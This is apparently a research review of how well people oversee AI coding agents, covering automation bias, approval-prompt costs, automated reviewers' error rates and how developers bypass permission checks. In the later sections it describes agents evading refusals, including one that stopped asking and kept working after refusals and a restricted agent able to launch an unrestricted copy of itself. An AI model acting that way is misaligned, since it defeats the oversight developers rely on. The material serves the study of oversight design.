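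Participants seldom realised their checks were inadequate. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). In the first half of the study, their average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. In the second half, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

They had a somewhat better sense of how hard they had tried, rating their thoroughness at 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Asking a reviewer "How thoroughly did you check?" may therefore be more useful than asking "Are you sure?", but only if the answer is compared with that reviewer's usual answers. People who generally rated themselves as thorough were not measurably more thorough than others.

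Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone to correcting and retesting the code, so the gap doesn't show that a longer review would have caught the missed defects. Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they fixed a defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not differ reliably between fixes and misses.

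### Does one failure make people more careful?

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results from the first three tasks. They made some extra check in about 91% of tasks in both halves, but in the second half their checks produced evidence of the defect more often. They also misread that evidence less often, once out of 20 times compared with 4 out of 15 in the first half.

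Practice and suspicion may each explain part of this. The suspicion showed in one participant's comment that the results suggested "a trap in the questions". Developers at work rarely find out promptly about the errors they have missed.

A visible failure during the tasks seemed to have a much shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more attentive and that their attention lapsed again after a single success.

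But the second group contained only six people, and they fixed 9% of silent defects, which is lower than that explanation predicts. If a correct task merely returned people to their usual level of care, they should have fixed about 39%, the rate among participants who had not yet met a visible failure in the same half. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the finding suggestive, and chance probably accounts for much of it.

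The second space-capsule experiment found a longer-lasting effect. The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. In the groups with the longest sessions, students who had seen the early failure went on opening 97% of the necessary readings even as their trust in the aid recovered, compared with 92% for the others.

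The difference may come from the kind of failure people had experienced. The students had seen a diagnosis that looked right but was wrong, which is the same problem they faced later. The programmers had seen a mistake that the automatic checks caught. That could have taught them to expect a warning whenever something was wrong, when they needed to learn that the checks could miss mistakes. This is a guess, since neither study compared the two kinds of failure.

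### Why it is easier to confirm than to refute

People tend to look for proof of an error only once they suspect there is one. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, observed this in a task that involved only checking. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's output. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short, working functions, each with an assertion that a language model had written, and asked whether the assertion was right.

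The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but did no better than chance on the wrong ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. Half of the assertions were wrong and the programmers' whole task was to check them, so neither the rarity of errors nor a failure to look can explain the misses.

The most lopsided example involved a function that returns the items two lists have in common, each listed once. The wrong assertion computed the expected answer by going through the first list, so a shared item that appeared twice there would also appear twice in the expected answer. The assertion works with ordinary lists, so a programmer has to think of trying a list with a repeated item to find the error. Only 10% of participants judged this assertion wrong, while 92% accepted the correct one for the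 same function.

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while considering five assertions each. The programmers judged an assertion wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example that would break it. But in 14 of the 18, they already thought the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. Programmers may therefore never try such an example on a wrong assertion that doesn't already look suspicious to them.

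Programmers did best when they could compare an assertion with the function's description one requirement at a time, because a missing requirement then stood out. A developer can check parts of a command the same way, for example by comparing the table's name with the one in the request. But neither the command nor the request lists what depends on the table, so the developer can't check that by comparing them.

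Some of the assertions came with a plain-language description in a comment, but on the whole these comments did not make participants more accurate. When a comment left out part of what the assertion did, participants were less accurate than with a complete comment, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). Approval prompts often carry a one-line description of the command, and a description that short will almost always omit something.

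People took 123 seconds on average to reject a wrong assertion and 97 to accept one. Someone in a hurry is therefore likely to err towards approval, even if they read everything.

### When checking is hard work

Researchers use the term verification complexity for how much work it takes to check a recommendation, including how many pieces of information a person has to find and combine. For example, finding everything that depends on a database table is a more complex check than running `pwd` to see the current directory.

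Older research put more weight on how busy people are. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. If so, a developer who gives an approval prompt their full attention should do fairly well. But Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis where the advice was hard to verify.

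The space-capsule experiment shows a modest effect of fault complexity. Students completed about 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex. Lyell and Coiera's conclusion rests on comparisons between very different studies, though, and they note that few of these tested whether people with an aid did significantly worse than people without one.

The existence of automation bias is less controversial. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers in 2012 and concluded that it is "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields", as quoted in the legal article *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. They estimated that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The effect was much larger in the space capsule, so its size evidently varies a great deal with the task.

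Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured checking directly. They had 120 senior medical students use a simulated system to prescribe a list of medicines for each of a series of invented patients. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient. Each student worked with correct alerts, with incorrect alerts and with no alerts. The incorrect alerts flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. The system also included a drug reference with the right answer, and the researchers had told students to believe it over the alerts.

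Students made more errors with the incorrect alerts than with no alerts, and were less likely to open the reference page for the dangerous medicine. With correct alerts, they opened it about as often as with no alerts, presumably because the alert pointed them to it. Students seem to have assumed that a medicine without an alert was safe. An agent that asks for approval of only some steps could lead people to assume that the other steps are safe.

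Opening the right page helped, but many students still made errors after doing so. With incorrect alerts, 46% of students missed the dangerous medicine despite having opened the page that explained the danger. With no alerts, 35% did the same, so trust in the system can't explain all of these errors. Some students may not have connected a warning on the page with a detail in the patient's history. When the alert was a false alarm, 45.9% of students rejected the safe medicine even though they had opened the page that contradicted the alert.

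Among students who opened any references, those who missed the danger spent 24.7% of their time reading them, and those who caught it spent 28.4%. This small difference in reading time doesn't explain why some students caught the danger and others missed it.

The experiment also varied how much there was to check, using short lists of three medicines and long lists of eight. Students with long lists spent a smaller share of their time on the references (19.5%, compared with 33.6%). Yet *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), the first report of the same experiment, found that longer lists did not lead to more automation bias errors. This is some evidence against verification complexity as an explanation. However, a longer list mainly adds more checks, and the check that mattered still meant reading one page and comparing it with the patient's details. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera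 suggest that even the short lists may have been complex enough to cause the problem.

### Wrong advice from a language model

The aids in these older experiments displayed short diagnoses or alerts. A language model can also generate arguments for its answer, and several recent studies have examined how those arguments affect doctors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

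Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the planted errors didn't lower results in those three cases, their effect on the cases with wrong advice was about twice the difference between the averages.

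The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with none. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, incorrect AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice, while correct advice helped them greatly (*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 2026). The same article notes that showing people the reasons behind an AI's recommendation does not reliably protect them, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong recommendation more. That is consistent with the programmers gaining nothing from comments.

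Talking with a model can also make people more confident in a worse answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, the increase in confidence was unjustified.

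None of these studies shows that a language model misleads people more than an older aid with the same error rate would. To find out, researchers would have to give some doctors a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and give others the same diagnosis as a fluent explanation.

### Does expertise help?

In some studies, experts catch more errors than less experienced people, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones and from 82% to 46%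 among the very experienced. Even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong with the image in front of them.

More skilled programmers also did better in *Looks Fine to Me*. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not measurably more thorough or successful than the others.

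Kaufman and colleagues, however, found no sign that programming experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted who judged assertions correctly. In HAT-Lab, where people used compromised agents, those with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than everyone else. Li and colleagues think that experts' specialised knowledge led them to trust the agent's process and pay too little attention to the content. For example, an engineer may see that an agent has read the files, called the right tools and produced a sensible report, but not check whether one of the files contained false information.

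These findings may be compatible if what matters is whether someone can work out the right answer without the agent. An experienced radiologist can form their own view of a mammogram, and a good programmer is more likely to ask what should happen to a refund. Experience with agents mostly teaches people how often agents are right, which is a reason to check less if they usually are. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, drawing on Goddard and colleagues, reports a similar split in earlier research, in which people rely less on technology as they become more confident in their own decisions, but familiarity with the technology can lead them to doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes.

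The assertion study could fit too. Its functions were short and came with descriptions, so even a fairly new programmer knew what each one should do. The hard part was thinking of an input that would break the assertion, and years of ordinary programming may not give much practice at that.

Li and colleagues found that people with a "security mindset", meaning a habit of being sceptical and making their own judgements, noticed attacks at a 39.5% higher rate than others. This supports the same idea, but the increase is relative. Applied to the 8.6% of people who noticed anything under the weakest warning, it would raise the figure only to about 12%.

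Another possible explanation is that expertise helps a little in every setting, but small studies sometimes miss the effect. To test the two explanations, researchers could recruit people who know the subject but not the agent, and people who know the agent but not the subject, and give both groups the same planted errors. Half of each group would write down what they thought the right action was before seeing the agent's proposal. If independent judgement protects people from missing errors, those who know the subject should catch more of them, and writing an answer first should help them more than it helps the experienced agent users.

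The people who benefit most from an AI's help may be the least able to check it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's lists of possible diagnoses improved less experienced doctors' performance but not specialists', and that biased lists removed much of the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with an AI when it is wrong.

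## What does handing steps back cost in time and output?

Every step an agent hands back takes someone's time, whether or not they find an error in it. The person has to read the request, and the agent usually does nothing more until they answer. If they were working on something else, they also have to find their place in it again. If they refuse a step that was safe, the agent has to find another way to do the job or give up on it.

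### Reading the prompts

Yan timed people supervising an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Those who decided on every action took about 8 seconds per prompt. The prompts were short and plain, such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35", so a shell command would presumably take longer to read properly.

Showing people fewer prompts saved less time than one might expect.

| Permission design | Prompts per person | Total time | Time per prompt |
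|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 18.0 | 142.1 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Model filters first | 10.0 | 120.0 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| User sets rules first | 10.9 | 128.8 seconds, including setup | 9.0 seconds |

The model's filter cut the number of prompts by 44% but the time spent by only 16%. It let the harmless actions through, so the remaining prompts were probably the ones people had to think about. People in the group that set standing rules spent about half a minute writing them, which used up most of the time they saved later. After adjustment, this group was 12.9 seconds faster than people who saw every prompt, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 46 seconds faster to 21 seconds slower. Yan expects the savings to add up over longer use because people set the rules only once. That seems likely, though nobody in the study used them for more than one simulated day.

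A few seconds per prompt matter more with coding agents, which ask far more often. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. At ten seconds each, reading those prompts would take two hours. With the automated reviewer, the agent stopped for the user three times.

Reading prompts is also tiring. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, who reads each request and approves it by hand, called the work exhausting. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83% of 203 developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Those activities include reviewing finished code and tracking changes across files, so approval prompts can account for only part of the strain.

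### Waiting and interruption

An agent that stops for approval has to wait until someone responds, which can take ten seconds if the person is watching or all night if they have gone home. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents every day, and 11 said they switch to other work while an agent runs. The researchers also observed 16 people using agents to build small web tools or generate videos. With the ordinary interface, people waited a median of 76 seconds for the agent, and they left its browser tab during 26 of 56 waits.

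These people were waiting for the agent to finish, and the study did not measure approval prompts, but someone who has left the tab may miss a prompt too. People who stay in the tab may also miss one. One interviewee said that they missed "all the time" the end of runs they were watching. With a side chat about the task, people left the tab less often (during 7 of 63 waits) but reported a higher mental workload.

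Waiting can easily take more time than reading. If the user is away for one in ten of those 720 stops and takes ten minutes to come back each time, the agent is idle for 12 hours, compared with two hours of reading. An idle agent is much cheaper than an idle person, unless someone needs the result.

The loss is greatest for work that could run unattended. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three sets of code changes by 5 a.m. An approval prompt soon after it started would have held it up until morning. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Her article is Anthropic publicity, so it features customers who like the product.

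When people come back to answer a prompt, their other work suffers. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes when the interruption came during architecture and security tasks. According to *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025), an experiment with wearable sensors linked interruptions to more stress when they came during code writing than during other programming tasks.

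Interruptions don't always make people slower overall. *Souffleur* (2026) cites research in which people finished interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort. But *Counting the Wait* (2026) lists slower performance and more errors among the effects of resuming a task. Perhaps people restart slowly and then hurry to make up the time. *Counting the Wait* also notes that interruptions do less harm at a natural break in the work.

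The recovery times apply to people who have moved on to something else, including those who run several agents at once. A developer who is watching the agent has no other task to return to, so adding ten minutes of recovery to every approval prompt would overstate the time lost. A thousand prompts would then take more than four working weeks. The Nuro engineer, however, usually has three or four sessions open. If four agents each ask a question every ten minutes, a question arrives every two and a half minutes on average, and the engineer never gets the ten minutes needed to recover.

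Some stops save time, however. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they step in because an agent has misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Answering a question early takes less time than undoing an hour of misdirected work, but a request to run the tests doesn't save time in this way.

### Refusing safe steps

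Players of scalex.dev's browser game refused the harmless clean-up of build files 45% of the time. They also refused 43% of requests to free a network port by stopping the program using it, which developers often need to do after a crash. Players who wrongly refused a request only lost points and faced a short delay. In a real project, a wrong refusal might have left the agent unable to rebuild or restart the software.

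Yan's participants did much better, refusing only about 6% of required actions when they saw every prompt. Standing rules can also block required actions without a prompt. Rules that participants set to "never" blocked 11 of them.

The time lost to a false rejection depends on what the agent does next. Anthropic says that when Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks a safe action, the agent has to retry once, because it learns that the action was blocked and usually finds another way. A person who answers "no" without a reason usually ends the agent's turn, and then has to explain what they want and restart the agent.

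Anthropic had to decide how many false rejections to accept when it built this reviewer. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real overreach. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut false rejections to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic uses both checks. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, using only the first check would wrongly block about 780 more safe actions for each additional case of overreach it caught.

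### Do people produce more without the prompts?

Anthropic reports that among business customers who have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). But people chose whether to use auto mode, and those who chose it may already have been more productive, so we can't conclude from this that approval prompts reduce developers' output by a fifth.

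In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that wanted to double its pull requests per engineer. Early adopters were already producing far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used any AI tool, by nearly two standard deviations. If the researchers had simply compared users with non-users, they would have attributed that whole gap to the tools. They instead compared each developer with their own earlier record, and found that pull requests rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and that the increase grew as they kept using it.

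At Microsoft, too, the busiest engineers were more likely to try a new agent. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found that engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying one than engineers who had created none. They estimate that adopters completed about 24% more pull requests than they would have without such agents. That gain comes from having an agent at all. Removing the agent's prompts is unlikely to add as much again, though it might for people who could then run agents overnight.

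The choice of mode also depends on the work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but checks each action by hand when an agent touches production systems. Slow, careful work like this then makes manual approval look slower, even if the approval prompts caused little of the delay.

Anthropic may get a better estimate from its own rollout. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for customers on its Team plan, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If prompts slow people down, output should have risen more among Team customers than among Enterprise customers in the following weeks.

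Even a reliable figure for pull requests would leave out the work of reviewing them. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality may not have suffered. But some of the time people save by not answering prompts could go into reviewing more code.

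### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple test can compare these costs with the damage that a review prevents. For each prompt, let:

- *p* be the share of steps that are dangerous,
- *d* be the detection rate,
- *L* be the loss avoided when the reviewer stops a dangerous step,
- *c* be the cost of a review, including any waiting and interruption,
- *f* be the false rejection rate, and
- *b* be the cost of a false rejection.

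Review is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *b*.

The left side is the average loss that reviewing one prompt prevents, and the right side is what the review costs on average.

Suppose, as before, that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that each prompt takes ten seconds to review, which is close to Yan's timings. Ignoring false rejections for now, reviewing 1,000 prompts takes about 2.8 hours. The table shows how much reviewing it takes to stop one dangerous command at the detection rates of Anthropic's testers (13.6%) and its automated reviewer (89%).

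| Prompts shown for each dangerous command | Time to review them | Review time per dangerous command stopped, at 13.6% | The same, at 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 20 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 20 | 3.3 minutes | 25 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

The 20-prompt row holds only if something selects the riskiest 20 of the 1,000 steps and the dangerous one is among them. Showing a random 20 would save time overall but wouldn't reduce the time spent per dangerous command stopped, because the dangerous one would nearly always be among the 980 unseen steps.

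Cutting the number that far takes a good filter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduces Claude Code's prompts by 84%, which would still leave 160 of the 1,000.

People should also pay more attention to a shorter list. With 20 prompts and the 17% detection rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session, people would spend about 20 minutes reviewing for each dangerous command they stopped. With 1,000 prompts and the testers' late-session rate of 5%, they would spend 56 hours.

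The 20-hour figure may overstate the time people need, because it combines a careful reader's speed with what was probably a careless reader's detection rate. If people who stop 13.6% of dangerous commands spend only two seconds on each prompt, they need about four hours per dangerous command stopped. The careful reader in the earlier example, who caught half, needed five and a half. Skimming may therefore take no more time per dangerous command stopped than careful reading, but it lets through about 86% of dangerous commands instead of half.

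False rejections add to the cost. If people refuse 3% of safe prompts, which is about how often Claude Code's users refuse prompts of any kind, and each refusal wastes two minutes, that adds an hour per 1,000 prompts. At $60 an hour, reviewing all 1,000 prompts costs about $227. With a 13.6% detection rate, the review saves money only if a dangerous command would do more than about $1,700 of damage.

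A very large loss can therefore justify even poor review. If the dangerous command would destroy a production database at a cost of $50,000, reviewing 1,000 prompts prevents an average of $6,800 in damage, 30 times what the review costs. But this holds only if one prompt in 1,000 is that dangerous. With the earlier mix of many $30 mistakes and a rare lost database, the average loss is about $530, and the review prevents $72 of it, less than the review costs. Reviewing only the 20 selected prompts would cost about $4.50 and still be well worth doing.

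The calculation also changes if an automated reviewer is already running, because human review then adds only the dangerous commands that people catch and the reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, there were 6 of these among 1,053 dangerous commands. If each prompt takes ten seconds to review and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, having people review everything as well would take nearly 490 hours for each additional dangerous command stopped. If people caught five times as many of the commands the reviewer missed, each would still take almost 100 hours.

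## Do users find ways around the restriction?

Developers who find approval prompts slow and tiring can tell the agent to ask less often, build something that answers for them, or turn the prompts off. Many Claude Code users have done at least one of these.

### From one command to every command

The mildest option is to answer "don't ask again" to a prompt for a command such as `npm test`, but prompts for other commands still appear. Developers can also write allow rules by hand in a settings file, each covering one exact command or every use of a program.

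Some rules permit far more than they seem to. For example, a developer who is tired of approving small scripts might allow every command that starts with `python`. Python, like Node, is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it is given, so the agent can then delete a folder with a line of Python without triggering a prompt. The developer may believe they still control deletions, because Claude Code still asks for approval before running `rm`, the usual deletion command.

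This gap matters because an agent may try another way after a refusal. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer felt it had got around the refusals. We don't know what the agent did, but a Python rule would make it easy for an agent to carry out a refused action without asking again.

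Others have automated their answers to permission prompts. An engineer at Nuro, the self-driving company, began building a program that sent each proposed action to a small model. According to Vorwerck, the model approved the routine 90% of actions and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack, a workplace messaging app. Nuro's engineers hated monitoring prompts, but the company thought letting them skip permissions was too dangerous. The engineer dropped the project when auto mode came out.

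Bypass mode removes the prompts. In Claude Code, this includes prompts for changes to `.claude`, the folder that holds a project's permission settings, according to Anthropic. An agent in bypass mode could therefore, in principle, loosen the rules that apply after the developer turns bypass mode off. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file at OpenAI that always allowed the command `codex exec --yolo`. This command starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off, so a restricted agent could launch an unrestricted one without asking anyone.

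A developer can also switch to a product that asks for approval less often. The makers' figures on rules and modes would not show this, because someone who leaves a product no longer appears in its statistics.

### How many people do this?

The most complete figures come from Anthropic and cover Claude Code users as of June 2026. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

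The 62% is easy to misread because it counts someone who once stopped the prompts about running tests the same as someone who never sees a prompt. The 25% is better evidence of people turning prompts off, but it is a share of sessions, so a fairly small group of heavy users could account for much of it.

Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules with much the same effect. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 97% of the people who wrote a rule had let the agent run almost any command. If they are shares of the rule writers, about 24% of all active users had done so.

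An outside study gives some reason to prefer the lower figure. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers published on the code-sharing site GitHub. The table shows how many files allowed certain programs to run without a prompt.

| Program allowed | Share of files | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files, and run any other command |
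| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files permanently |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any web address |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send code changes to a shared or public copy |
| `python` | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
| `node` | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

At most 31.5% of files contain any of the last three rules, far below 97%. The comparison is rough because a user with several projects can have several files, and one broad rule in any of them would be enough to count that user in Anthropic's figures. Developers also normally leave these files out of the code they share, so those in UpGuard's sample may be less careful than most.

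A person can get around the restriction without meaning to. The `find` rule looks like permission to search for files, but `find` has an option that runs other commands on whatever it finds. UpGuard explains that after a user has approved similar actions several times, Claude Code may suggest a broader rule that covers the program with any arguments. A developer who accepts may only have wanted to stop a repetitive question. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that blocked a command outright.

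Narrow rules take more work. A manager at Garner Health, another of the companies in Vorwerck's article, said it was tedious to keep adding approved commands to a list by hand and then see Claude Code reject combinations of them. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over what agents can do or access. Some people probably write broad rules because narrow ones keep failing.

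Other makers of agents say less about how common this is. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command starting with `python`, but give no number. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, don't say how many users of the coding tool Cursor turned the prompts off. They do say that some business customers had previously seen about 40% of agent actions blocked, which would give users a strong motive to look for a way around the restriction.

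According to Anthropic, prompts were pushing engineers at the software company Gusto towards skipping permission checks altogether. One Gusto engineer wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks. Neither Anthropic nor Vorwerck says how many of Gusto's engineers had used bypass mode.

People seem to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study from February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5%. Some may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is still a form of oversight if they are at the screen. People who keep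 using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

The approval rate rose from 93% to 97% during 2026, and the growth of allow rules can't explain the rise. These rules mostly remove prompts for harmless commands, so the remaining prompts should be riskier, and careful users should refuse more of them. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands over that time, which would raise the approval rate.

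### Wanting to be asked

When Yan let people set permissions in advance, they mostly chose to be asked each time. Thirty-five participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four.

Part of the reason may be that the categories were too broad. One rule had to cover both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't. When participants had earlier given different answers about two examples of the same kind of action, they sensibly chose "ask" in 53 of 66 cases. But when they had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, they wrote the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

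Access to private information is the clearest case. Nothing in the simulated day required it, so "never" would have stopped both of the assistant's attempts without blocking anything participants needed. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known that the assistant would have no good reason to look, so it was reasonable to want to decide when the time came.

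When asked to approve an overreach action, however, users mostly said yes. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Some developers have the same preference. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time. They may not read each request, though. The published results don't show how many of them were among the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully.

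People can want to be asked and still fail to check. Choosing "ask" takes no effort and keeps the option to refuse, but checking takes effort at every prompt, when the person is trying to get something done. People who choose "ask" for deletions may also be picturing a suspicious one, while most of the deletions they later see are ordinary. They can also welcome prompts for other reasons, such as seeing what the agent is doing.

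Yan's result conflicts with the Claude Code figures less than it first seems to. His participants chose their rules before seeing any prompts and then answered about 11, while a developer can face dozens or hundreds in a day. After a week at that volume, they might well have changed some of their "ask" rules to "allow", but the experiment covered only one simulated day.

### The same problem in offices and hospitals

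People were working around safety checks long before AI agents. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about their employers' security rules. The researchers argue that people weigh the burden of a rule against what they gain from it, and comply less once the burden reaches the limit of what they will tolerate. They recommend that employers treat staff's willingness to comply as limited and use it where it matters most.

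On this view, every harmless prompt uses up some of the patience that a developer will need for a dangerous one. This also explains why developers who run out of patience look for a way to stop the prompts. Habituation doesn't explain that, because a habituated developer keeps pressing "yes" without noticing and has no particular reason to change the settings.

*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a later study of 126 employees, identified conflict with productive work as the main reason people break security rules. That supports the idea that the burden of following rules drives behaviour, but not necessarily the idea that all rules draw on a single budget. An employee worn out by all the rules together could give much the same account in an interview as one annoyed by a single bad rule. If there is a single budget, an employer could make developers more patient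 with prompts by getting rid of pointless password changes; otherwise, it has to fix the prompts themselves.

Workarounds have been measured better in hospitals. Many hospitals have nurses scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving it. A computer compares both with the prescription and raises an alert if they don't match. *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) drew on observation, staff interviews and records of overridden alerts, and traced most workarounds to poor design. Some medicines had no barcode, some labels covered the barcode, and nurses sometimes had to wake a patient to scan the wristband. The paper recommended that hospitals make the procedure easier to follow than to work around.

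*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports at least one workaround in 62.7% of the 5,793 times observers watched a nurse give a medicine in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew that someone was observing them but not exactly what for. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer, which would raise a rate of 40%, for example, to about 79%. Nurses with more than two years' experience were not significantly more or less likely to use workarounds than newer nurses.

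Many of these nurses were probably still checking in some way. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of nurses using electronic medication records, describes some who left the computer in the corridor and memorised the patient's details or the list of medicines. They then checked against memory instead of the record, which is worse than using the record but better than not checking at all.

The 62.7% also includes cases that nurses could hardly have avoided, such as patients who had no barcode on their wristband. The observers never had to step in to prevent a dangerous error. An earlier analysis by the same group did link workarounds to medication errors, though a busy shift could cause both. Van der Veen and colleagues cite several studies in which errors fell substantially after hospitals introduced barcode scanning, so a check can be worth having even if people often get around it.

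The same can't be assumed of approval prompts, because a scanner does the comparing itself. It will still alert a tired nurse who scans the wrong patient's wristband, so skipping the scan removes a check that works. An approval prompt protects a tired developer only if they read it carefully, so skipping it loses only what they would have caught. For Anthropic's testers late in a session, that was about one dangerous command in twenty.

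### When a workaround is sensible

Bypass mode can be a good choice when a developer runs the agent in a container (a sealed-off environment on the computer) with a copy of the code and no passwords, because about the worst the agent can do is ruin the copy. But on a laptop connected to a production database, there may be nothing outside the model to stop it from deleting customers' data.

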